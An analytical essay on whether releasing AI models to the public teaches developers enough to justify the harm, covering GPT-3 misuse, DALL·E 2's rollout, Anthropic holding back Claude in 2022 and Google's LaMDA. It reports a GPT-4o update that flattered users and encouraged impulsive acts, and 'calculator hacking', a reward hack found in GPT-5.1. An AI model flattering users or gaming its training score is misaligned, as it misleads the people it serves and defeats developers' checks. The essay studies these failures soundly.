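A release is justified only if what people gain from it, including what they learn, exceeds the harm it is likely to cause. If OpenAI is right that progress is continuous, lessons from one model carry over to the next and make its dangers easier to estimate. This makes the lessons more valuable, but not necessarily worth the harm of getting them. OpenAI recognised this in 2023 when it said that the balance between benefit and harm could shift.

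Trager pointed out that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often, with minor changes each time. He doubted that this described OpenAI, whose new systems could differ a lot from earlier ones. Even smooth progress can produce large jumps between models if releases are infrequent. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% between monthly releases but eightfold between yearly ones.

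This partly supports OpenAI's position, because a developer that holds back several models in a row gives the public a bigger shock when it finally releases one. But very frequent releases leave little time to learn from each model. Solaiman noted of earlier models that research on social effects can take months or years. A developer could release several more models before learning how the first one affected society.

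Faster research makes this harder. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since it began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and that AI agents now handled much of the troubleshooting that had once taken up staff time. People still set the research priorities and decided what to deploy. They had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Even so, research is moving towards the acceleration that OpenAI predicted in 2023, when it said a slower pace would help make the transition safer.

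A smooth rise in ability can also cause a sudden rise in harm. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps, and all of them must succeed. A model that completes each step 80% of the time will finish the attack about 1% of the time, while one that completes each step 95% of the time will finish about 36% of the time. Tests of single steps would show only a modest improvement. Mowshowitz made the related point that an AI may be of limited use while it still needs a person for one last part of a job, so removing that need can matter far more than the previous improvements did.

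Learning from mistakes works best when people can recover from them. A developer can correct a chatbot's bad medical advice for later users, but if a model helps someone start an epidemic, better safeguards on the next model will not undo the deaths. If each release independently had a 2% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one over 20 releases would be about 33%. Continuity might help a developer notice that the risk is rising, but only if earlier, milder harms give some warning of the disaster.

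Mowshowitz supported releasing models under the conditions of 2025, with proper precautions, provided a company used iterative deployment partly "to figure out when to stop". He thought GPT-2 illustrated this well. Nobody knew what the model's effects would be, so OpenAI tested the theory that it was harmless. The theory proved right, but the concerns look silly only in hindsight. A company that responds to exponential growth only after seeing its effects will respond too late.

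Mowshowitz overstated OpenAI's control when he said it had run this test while still able to turn the model off. OpenAI had published the weights of each version, so it could refuse to publish a larger one but could not withdraw those already out. Mowshowitz distinguished between open and closed iterative deployment, and argued that a company can responsibly move much faster with a closed model because it has better options if something goes wrong. By that reasoning, GPT-2 was a riskier form of iterative deployment than the API that followed it, so the case for caution was stronger.

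Some consequences of a release have little to do with the model's faults. Mowshowitz thought ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a rush of interest and spending on AI, bring OpenAI money and attention, and help turn it into a product company. People can disagree about whether these effects were good, but the answer depends little on whether progress is continuous. He also worried that a company that releases each model as soon as it is ready encourages others to do the same.

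Deployment can change later models as well as reveal facts about the current one. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained a series of models on planning problems, each on data that users had selected from the previous model's deployment. Later models could find much longer plans than the first ones. The team showed mathematically that this process amounts to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. Because the reward came from users' choices and nobody had written it down, it could affect later models in unexpected ways. This applies to commercial models to some extent. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it.

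### How much could limited access teach?

OpenAI's argument also assumes that developers must give the current system to everyone in order to learn from it, and the post does not defend this assumption. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do it. Drug companies do experiment on people, but they begin with small groups of volunteers and need a regulator's permission to continue. His comparison with other industries therefore supports testing with limited groups more than it supports a ban on learning from use.

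A limited trial is enough to find many faults. If a problem affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 200 people, the size of DALL·E 2's first preview, has only a 2% chance of including anyone affected. A trial with 30,000 people, still a tiny fraction of the public, has a 95% chance. Releasing more widely than that mostly turns up rarer problems.

But a company that gives access only to trusted users will learn little about what malicious people would do, and unexpected forms of misuse were among the main lessons that OpenAI drew from the API. Limited access also does little to help society adapt. In *Our approach to AI safety*, OpenAI argued that first-hand experience had helped bring people into the debate about AI. A private trial can't give the public that experience, though access to an older model may be enough.

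OpenAI researchers have since tested a way to predict a model's behaviour before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older version of ChatGPT, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user. They then had a new model write the next reply, and another model checked the replies for misbehaviour such as deceiving the user. After release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the actual rates. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

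When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time, in the categories where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's existing tests. Predictions from those tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, were right 54% of the time. The method also found "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, a new form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its training is scored. OpenAI could have caught it before release had it been using the method then.

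The study also gives a rough test of continuity. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's predictions with the assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate. Many rates had barely changed, as the continuous view would suggest. But in 11 of the 20 categories, the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of those. So even though the two models were closely related, the older model's rate was an unreliable predictor of the newer one's for more than half of the measured behaviours.

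The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimated that without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering could probably remove many of those differences, so the error is weak evidence that only a full release can reveal such problems.

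A simulation still needs conversations from earlier releases, though not necessarily the developer's own. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were weaker but still informative. The researchers set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, so they could miss one that occurred 20 times in a million conversations. The old model's conversations will also not include people who come to a new model because it can do something harmful that the old one could not.

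## What OpenAI learned by releasing: GPT-3, DALL·E 2 and GPT-4o

OpenAI claims that developers learn things about safety from the use of their products that they cannot learn from testing. GPT-3, DALL·E 2 and GPT-4o are good cases for checking this claim because OpenAI wrote about what it learned from each. Even when a lesson is real, it matters how many people needed access before OpenAI could learn it, and who was harmed in the meantime.

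### GPT-3 and unexpected misuse

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to approved customers in June 2020, it had much the same worries as with GPT-2. It designed its rules and monitoring mainly to catch misleading political content and, later, malicious code written with its programming model, Codex. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once.

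By March 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3 for purposes that went well beyond propaganda. Some advertised dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI hadn't foreseen some of this misuse and hadn't expected the rest to be so common. It admitted it had sometimes been slow to act because it had no clear policy on what it found.

OpenAI ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the length limit had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be a greater risk than long articles.

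OpenAI used some of these lessons to improve later models. It built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect hateful, violent or erotic output, and used them to filter its training data. It had filtered GPT-3's data less aggressively because it initially considered the model an internal research project. It also found that academic tests of harmful output often didn't match the misuse it was seeing.

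OpenAI did not need a fully public release to learn most of this. It kept its waiting list until November 2021, so for about 17 of the 21 months before it published these lessons, it learned from customers it had approved. Those customers could release products to the public only after OpenAI had reviewed them. The finding about length came from an even smaller trial.

OpenAI could not have learned from testing alone how common each kind of misuse would be. It had named spam as a danger of GPT-2 in 2019, and it banned spam from the API in 2020. Testers could easily have shown that GPT-3 would write an advertisement for a fake cure, but they couldn't have known how many people would ask for one.

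Even then, OpenAI could count only the people it caught. Suppose 1,000 spammers and 100 propagandists use a service. The company catches 500 of the spammers, who send thousands of similar requests, but only 5 of the propagandists, who are more careful. It may conclude that spammers are 100 times as common as propagandists, when they are only 10 times as common. The count also leaves out people who never applied, people whose applications OpenAI rejected and people who used a model that nobody monitored. A government's propaganda office, for example, had good reason not to apply, because applicants had to describe their product to an American company.

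A count of offenders doesn't measure harm, since one successful influence operation could do more harm than hundreds of spammers. OpenAI didn't publish a breakdown of its cases in 2022, though it said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year.

Much of the harm OpenAI learned from fell on people who had never signed up for GPT-3, such as those who received the medical spam. GPT-3 also disproportionately associated Muslims with violence. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI knew about the model's biases when it gave vetted companies access for commercial use. Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on OpenAI's policy team, told Vox in 2021 that the company had so far let scholars study bias while customers were already using the model, and that maybe this should change.

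### AI-written propaganda since GPT-2

State-linked propagandists did later use OpenAI's models, and the company has published reports on them since 2024. It has found some of the cheap, mass-produced articles and posts it feared in 2019, but much of the propagandists' ChatGPT use that it sees is more like office work.

In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to Russian operators who ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It was the most successful operation that OpenAI says it has disrupted. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and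 Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, seem to have written much of what the centre published. But the operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

OpenAI rated this operation Category 5 on a six-point impact scale, the first time it had given that rating to an operation it disrupted. Such ratings should be read with some caution, because OpenAI was reading reports that operators wrote to a superior, and the operators had a reason to exaggerate their success.

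Other cases from 2026 are mixed. An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on the same day was closer to the original fear, since it placed almost 100 articles in the press under fake bylines. In June, OpenAI described two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that were trying to influence American debates about AI. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the accounts used ChatGPT to write social media posts, but also asked it for code to automate logins and had it tidy lists of usernames and links.

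These reports have the same weakness as the 2022 count, because OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that propagandists and criminals may use different AI models at different stages of their work. If a group wrote its reports with ChatGPT but mass-produced its propaganda articles with an open-weight model on its own computers, OpenAI would see only the work on the reports.

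Independent research gives more support to the original fear. In a study published in PNAS Nexus in 2025, Morgan Wack and colleagues examined a Russia-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. After its operators began using AI to write articles, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the newer articles about as persuasive as the old ones. This matches OpenAI's 2019 warning that AI could let propagandists produce more with the same effort and no loss of quality. The study did not measure how many people changed their minds after reading the site.

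Researchers can measure persuasion without releasing a model to the public. In a 2025 study in Science, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But an experiment with volunteers cannot show who will run a covert campaign or how they will organise it.

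To detect state-linked misuse, OpenAI needed a widely available product, since a Russian propagandist would not get into a trial for trusted users. It also needed to host the models itself. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT had refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same person had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which gave OpenAI evidence of a much larger effort to suppress dissent. In an earlier case, OpenAI worked with Microsoft to cut off state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI pointed out that if it had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models themselves and it would never have seen them.

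This is some of the best evidence for iterative deployment, but OpenAI got it from operations that were already under way. In August 2026 it banned Russian accounts that were promoting a supposed think tank in Israel. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that researchers said the think tank had falsely claimed them as affiliates. What OpenAI learned came from an operation that harmed these researchers and the readers of the propaganda, although the operators might have done the same with another company's model.

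### DALL·E 2 and its rivals

OpenAI was more careful with DALL·E 2, its image generator, than it had been with GPT-3. In February 2022, before any release, it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws. Vox reported that one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only, and OpenAI did so. It also barred commercial use of the images at first.

Before OpenAI released DALL·E 2, its researchers found that removing sexual images from the training data to protect women from one kind of harm also made the model produce fewer images of women in general.

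Access then widened over about five months, while competitors opened their own image generators:

| Date in 2022 | DALL·E 2 | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| April | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users | |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week | |
| Mid-July | | Midjourney opens to the public |
| 20 July | OpenAI starts inviting a million people and selling credits | |
| 22 August | | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion's weights |
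| 28 September | Anyone can sign up | |

OpenAI did learn from the early stages. By 18 May, users had made more than three million images. Jang reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, or fewer than 15 per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. But these users were hand-picked, and OpenAI had asked them not to share realistic images containing faces, so this low rate is weak evidence of what the general public would do.

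Preview users also flagged biased images, which helped OpenAI develop a fix for prompts such as "firefighter" that describe a person without giving a race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, after the change, people in an internal evaluation were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI had known about the bias from the start and had published examples of it, so the preview mainly helped the company correct the problem and check the result.

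It is much less clear that these lessons determined how fast OpenAI widened access. In May it was admitting 1,000 people a week, and at that rate it would have taken 19 years to reach a million users. Nine weeks later, OpenAI began inviting a million people "over the coming weeks". It described better filters in its July and September announcements, but it gave no new figure for violations and had set no threshold for moving to the next stage. An outsider therefore can't tell what OpenAI had learned by July that justified such a large jump.

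Competition is an obvious alternative explanation. OpenAI ended its waiting list 37 days after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* mentioned the growing number of more accessible image generators when it reported the decision. Brundage, who was still at OpenAI, had told Vox in the spring that some of the company's researchers were excited to release DALL·E 2 because they saw others catching up. He also defended the preview as a way to learn things that OpenAI couldn't predict, and both motives were probably real.

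Competition could explain the order of events, but so could OpenAI improving its filters and buying more computers. Jang had said in May, before either the July or the August release, that OpenAI hoped to admit people faster as it gained confidence in its safeguards. Michigan Public (2022) reported in July that OpenAI had limited access partly because it was worried about server capacity. What OpenAI learned probably made it comfortable with a wide release, while competition and server capacity had more influence on the date.

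Stable Diffusion partly shows what would have happened if OpenAI had kept DALL·E 2 restricted. Willison (2022) explained in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run the model at home. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* included a safety filter that was on by default, but users could readily adjust it, and the licence made them responsible for using the model ethically. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022), competing systems lacked DALL·E's filters and could produce realistic faces and pornography. So by late August, people who wanted to make images that OpenAI blocked could use other systems, and keeping the waiting list longer would have done little to stop them.

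OpenAI may have helped bring this about. In a document on DALL·E 2's risks, it had warned that even a harmless preview could motivate others to invest in similar technology. Nobody knows whether DALL·E 2 made Stable Diffusion appear sooner, or by how much, but limiting a trial does not remove this risk when the whole world can read about it.

The safety lessons OpenAI described in most detail came from outside testers and the preview. OpenAI said in September that real-world use had also led to stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse, but it gave no example of a problem that only a million users could have exposed. A small trial was enough to find one important fault in the next model. Before its launch in 2023, early testers found that it could produce images of public figures, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

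OpenAI charged DALL·E 2 users $15 for 115 credits. As with GPT-3, the risks often fell on people who didn't use the model, including people who might appear in fake images, groups that the model stereotyped and illustrators who might lose work.

### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

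OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. Most of what is known about its decision comes from the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later. Willison (2025), in a piece with the same title, recalled finding the first explanation "relatively thin" and praised the second as much more thorough.

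OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, using several signals to score the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.95. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.67. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.775 to 0.75. Changing only the weight given to ratings is therefore enough to make training push the model towards flattery.

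OpenAI had several warnings before it released the update. Its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour prohibited sycophancy. It was also researching emotional reliance, but this work wasn't yet part of its pre-launch checks. Most importantly, some expert testers said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it.

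The other results looked good. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts, but released it on the basis of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test missed the problem because OpenAI was judging the update partly by the same kind of feedback it had used in training. A model that has learned to win people's approval will do well on a test of whether people approve of it, however many people take part. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a trial limited to 1% of them would have included five million people. The test's failure therefore doesn't prove that only a full release could have revealed the problem.

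A different trial could probably have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy. In experiments reported in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues had about 1,600 people consider personal conflicts with the help of AI models. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the answers more highly and trusted the model more. The researchers found this with far fewer people than use ChatGPT because they measured how the answers affected people as well as whether people liked them.

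The full release very quickly showed OpenAI how bad the problem was. The company also said it had come to recognise how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Deployment revealed this, and testers alone would have struggled to discover it. But OpenAI could have learned it by studying how people used the previous version, without releasing a new one to everyone.

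OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let more volunteers try some updates before launch. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. OpenAI had therefore concluded from a release that it should be more willing to hold models back. That conclusion does well on the outcome test, because OpenAI would have had little reason to reach it if the update had gone smoothly. It would also limit what the company can do, though so far it is only a promise.

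The harm is difficult to measure. In its two posts, OpenAI acknowledged that sycophancy could cause distress and raise mental health concerns, but it did not estimate how many people the update had affected. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility. The update cannot have contributed to Raine's death, because he died on 11 April, two weeks before its release, and the lawsuit is about GPT-4o's behavior more generally. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, with allegations that included other suicides and delusions.

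These claims are for courts to decide, and they don't establish how often ChatGPT harms people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That doesn't establish how often ChatGPT causes harm either, because people who are already in distress may turn to a chatbot for help. Cheng and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but they measured attitudes after brief exchanges, not illness or death.

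Users experienced the April update's problems without having agreed to test it. OpenAI didn't announce the change in advance because it had expected the effect to be subtle. People who asked ChatGPT for advice that weekend had no warning that it had become more likely to agree with them.

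## Claude in 2022: a chatbot held back before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, a capable chatbot, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. That summer, according to Perrigo, Amodei decided not to release it and to continue testing it internally. The company had about 50 employees and was little more than a year old. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, on 30 November, and Fortune reported that anyone could sign up and use it for free.

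Anthropic then tested Claude with a few business partners and opened it to more customers on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Amodei later put the delay at roughly six months. More than three of those months came after ChatGPT's release, when waiting could no longer prevent a race. If holding Claude back postponed the race, it did so by about three months, or perhaps six if the spring version was already fit for public release.

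### How the explanation changed

*Core views on AI safety* contains Anthropic's first public explanation for holding Claude back, in a short passage about research that makes models more capable. The company said it generally didn't publish such research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress, and that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities. It had therefore prioritized safety research with Claude over releasing it, and had begun to deploy Claude now that the gap with the best public systems had narrowed. The passage doesn't mention a race or lost revenue, although elsewhere in the document Anthropic warned that competition could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems.

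By mid-2024, the main reason Amodei gave for holding Claude back had become his wish to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He told Perrigo he suspected that he had been right, but said "it's not totally clear-cut." Perrigo estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

Amodei gave two reasons for holding the chatbot back in early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The technology was so new that Anthropic wasn't sure of its safety properties, and the company wasn't sure it wanted to be the one that started a race. He thought the delay had real commercial consequences but "set the culture of the company."

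He sounded more confident about the benefits in February 2026, on a podcast hosted by the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. NDTV quoted him as saying that Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave it too little time to build the systems safely. He said waiting had been "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, but "probably the world gained a few months."

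In every account of the delay, Anthropic worried that releasing Claude would make others move faster, and it wanted more time for safety work. The delay's downside and the claim that it had achieved something appear only in later accounts.

In 2023, Anthropic had tied Claude's release to a condition that Amodei's 2026 account also left out, that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The condition is sensible because a model only slightly better than what people can already use gives rivals little new reason to hurry. OpenAI had made much the same argument for publishing the last version of GPT-2. Applied as a general rule, the condition would also have limited Anthropic's later releases. Amodei's account does not restrict them, because he called the situation a "one-time overhang", apparently meaning that a company would not again hold a model so far ahead of anything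 the public had seen.

All of these explanations date from after ChatGPT, and Anthropic has not published a record of what its leaders weighed in the summer of 2022. Some evidence suggests that the thinking was older. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei argued at OpenAI after GPT-2 that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. The lead would give its researchers time to make the models safe. If Hao is right, Amodei already believed before Claude that a careful company should be at the frontier, and Anthropic applied the idea when it held Claude back.

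### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did

Kevin Roose of the New York Times, citing unnamed insiders, reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 early that year, along with some chatbots. By his account, OpenAI's leaders told surprised employees in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot quickly using an older model. Some executives worried that a rival would release one first, and they thought an early launch would bring in feedback they could use to improve GPT-4. ChatGPT was ready 13 days after employees got the instruction.

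*Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, an Atlantic article by Hao and Charlie Warzel, reported that OpenAI's executives had heard that the rival, Anthropic, was working on a chatbot. The executives told staff that the launch was a low-key research preview and justified it by iterative deployment, but they seem to have chosen the date because of competition.

Some people who follow AI safety tell a stronger story, in which someone connected with OpenAI saw or heard about a demonstration of Claude and was impressed, and OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely as a result. This is conjecture, and OpenAI's disclosures about ChatGPT make it less likely. The model behind ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, at about the same time as Claude, and Roose reported that OpenAI already had an unreleased chatbot to build on. News of Claude could have affected when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but it is much less likely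 to be the reason OpenAI had a chatbot to launch.

Even the weaker story makes it harder to credit Anthropic with a delay. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched a chatbot alongside GPT-4 in March 2023, rumours of Claude brought the launch forward by about three and a half months. Anthropic had delayed the arrival of a popular chatbot by about three months by not releasing Claude, so the two effects roughly cancel out. The race started later than it would have if Anthropic had released Claude in August 2022, but it may have started sooner than if Anthropic had never built Claude. Amodei is making only the first comparison when he says that the world gained a few months.

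These figures are rough. OpenAI's original plan might have slipped, and its executives might have worried about Google or another rival even if they had never heard of Claude.

The model in Ding (2026), *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, offers a way to think about such a reaction. A company decides whether to speed up without knowing how far along its rival is. Speeding up is worth *v*<sub>H</sub> if the rival is advanced but can still be caught, and a smaller amount, *v*<sub>L</sub>, if the rival is not advanced. It also reduces the company's payoff by *c*, plus an extra *h* if there is proof that the technology is dangerous. With such proof, the company speeds up when it thinks the chance that its rival is advanced is at least (*c* + *h* − *v*<sub>L</sub>)/(*v*<sub>H</sub> − *v*<sub>L</sub>).

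For example, if the two gains are 10 and 2, *c* is 4 and *h* is 2, the threshold is 50%. Ding focuses on public safety warnings, which give a rival evidence of both progress and danger, while a rumour about a good chatbot is evidence only of progress. If the rival sees no danger, *h* drops out and the threshold falls to 25%. So a leak can be more likely than a warning to make a rival hurry, even though the company that built the model was keeping quiet out of caution.

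Ding also gives a recent example of OpenAI reacting to rumours. By its own account, the company started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing that someone outside the company had made a breakthrough. Although mathematics in 2026 is very different from chatbots in 2022, the example makes the reporting about ChatGPT more believable.

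Anthropic published research on its chatbot while holding back the product. In April 2022 it published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which described how it had used people's ratings to turn a language model into an assistant, and it released much of the ratings data. *Core views on AI safety* classes this as "alignment capabilities" research, which makes models more helpful and honest, and acknowledges that such techniques are often economically valuable. OpenAI had developed the basic technique earlier, when Amodei worked there, so it didn't need the paper to learn it. But anyone who read the paper knew that Anthropic had an assistant that worked well.

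### Would Claude have started the race?

Other companies released chatbots shortly before ChatGPT. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to Americans in August 2022, and Character.AI, a start-up founded by former Google engineers, opened its service to the public in September. People mostly noticed BlenderBot's offensive remarks and its criticism of Meta. Neither launch set off a race, so the quality of the model and its presentation must have mattered as well as its public release.

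Claude was probably much better than BlenderBot, but nobody knows whether it would have been as popular as ChatGPT. OpenAI itself did not expect ChatGPT's success. Hao and Warzel reported that when staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users in five days. Anthropic was less well known than OpenAI and would have had to find the computing power to serve that many users for free.

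Amodei's claims that holding Claude back cost Anthropic a great deal of money and postponed a race for a while both depend on whether Claude would have been a sensation, which is uncertain. If only enthusiasts would have noticed it, Anthropic gave up little and didn't delay the race.

The benefit of the extra months is also unclear. Perrigo pointed out that ChatGPT alerted regulators to risks that Amodei had been worrying about for years. If governments needed a popular chatbot to notice those risks, holding Claude back for three months also delayed their start by three months. The world gained only to the extent that someone used the time well. Anthropic did some useful work, publishing its research in December 2022 on constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written set of principles, which it used for the Claude it released. But in explaining the delay, Amodei has not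 described a danger that Anthropic found or a fault that it fixed through the additional testing.

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei also gave a reason to doubt how much such testing can achieve. He said developers don't truly know what their models can do "until they're deployed to a million people." OpenAI makes the same argument for iterative deployment. Amodei's solution is to monitor how people use each model, hoping to find early signs of what might go wrong with the next one. Holding back a first model for basic checks is consistent with this view, but it suggests that by 2025 the two companies disagreed less about learning from release than their reputations imply.

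### Google's LaMDA

Google held back a chatbot for longer than Anthropic did. In May 2021, about 18 months before ChatGPT, it demonstrated LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public use it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had refused, saying it didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both engineers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI. In August 2022, Google began to let small groups of people try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations.

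Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google reconsidered its caution about releasing AI. At first its leaders defended that caution. CNBC reported that in December 2022 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI research, told employees that a chatbot's wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. But the New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red". In January it reported that the company planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI.

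Google announced its chatbot Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. Google's promotional material included a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and after people noticed, its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. According to Bloomberg, some employees who tested Bard before its release thought it was not ready, and one begged the company not to launch it. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March, a week after Anthropic opened Claude.

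Pichai and Google co-founder Sergey Brin have since treated the delay mainly as a question of business and product quality, and neither claimed that holding LaMDA back had protected the public. In 2025 Pichai gave OpenAI credit for going first, but said that Google's chatbot had still had too many problems for a company of its standing to release. He thought Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway. Brin was more critical, saying that Google had invested too little and had been too scared to release chatbots because they say dumb things.

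LaMDA gives some indirect evidence of what Anthropic's restraint could achieve. Google, which had far more money and computing power than Anthropic, had the chatbot for well over a year. It might have caused a sensation, but no race to release chatbots began. This suggests that restraint can delay a race as long as every company able to start one holds back. Anthropic's decision extended the delay by about three months, until OpenAI released ChatGPT.

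The comparison also makes it harder to infer a company's motives from its behaviour. Google and Anthropic both kept a chatbot from the public before ChatGPT, then released one within four months of ChatGPT's launch. But Google was protecting its reputation and search business, while Anthropic says it was trying to prevent a race.

### The delay as a costly signal

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined Anthropic's decision in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023). The paper asks how governments and companies can make their intentions on AI believable. It counts a signal as costly if the sender will pay a price for going back on it, and describes four kinds:

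- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, such as the price of a testing facility.
- Installment costs fall due in the future, as with a promise of continuing inspections.
- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can make them back over time.

The paper put Claude's delay in the third group because Anthropic lost potential revenue for as long as it waited. It concluded that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by holding Claude back until another company had released a similar product, and had shown that it wanted to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". It contrasted the delay with the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4, a long account of the model's risks. Researchers liked the system card, but the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier overshadowed it as a signal of OpenAI's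 commitment to safety.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board. Altman confronted her about the paper that autumn, and the New Yorker reported that she apologised to the board for not anticipating how people might see it. It also reported that other directors felt Altman had misrepresented their views while trying to have her removed. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he returned within days.

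The paper's argument has some merit. Anthropic was a small company that needed money, and a company that cared only about growth would probably have launched Claude. Perrigo also found that many people in AI safety saw the decision to hold it back as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money and acclaim.

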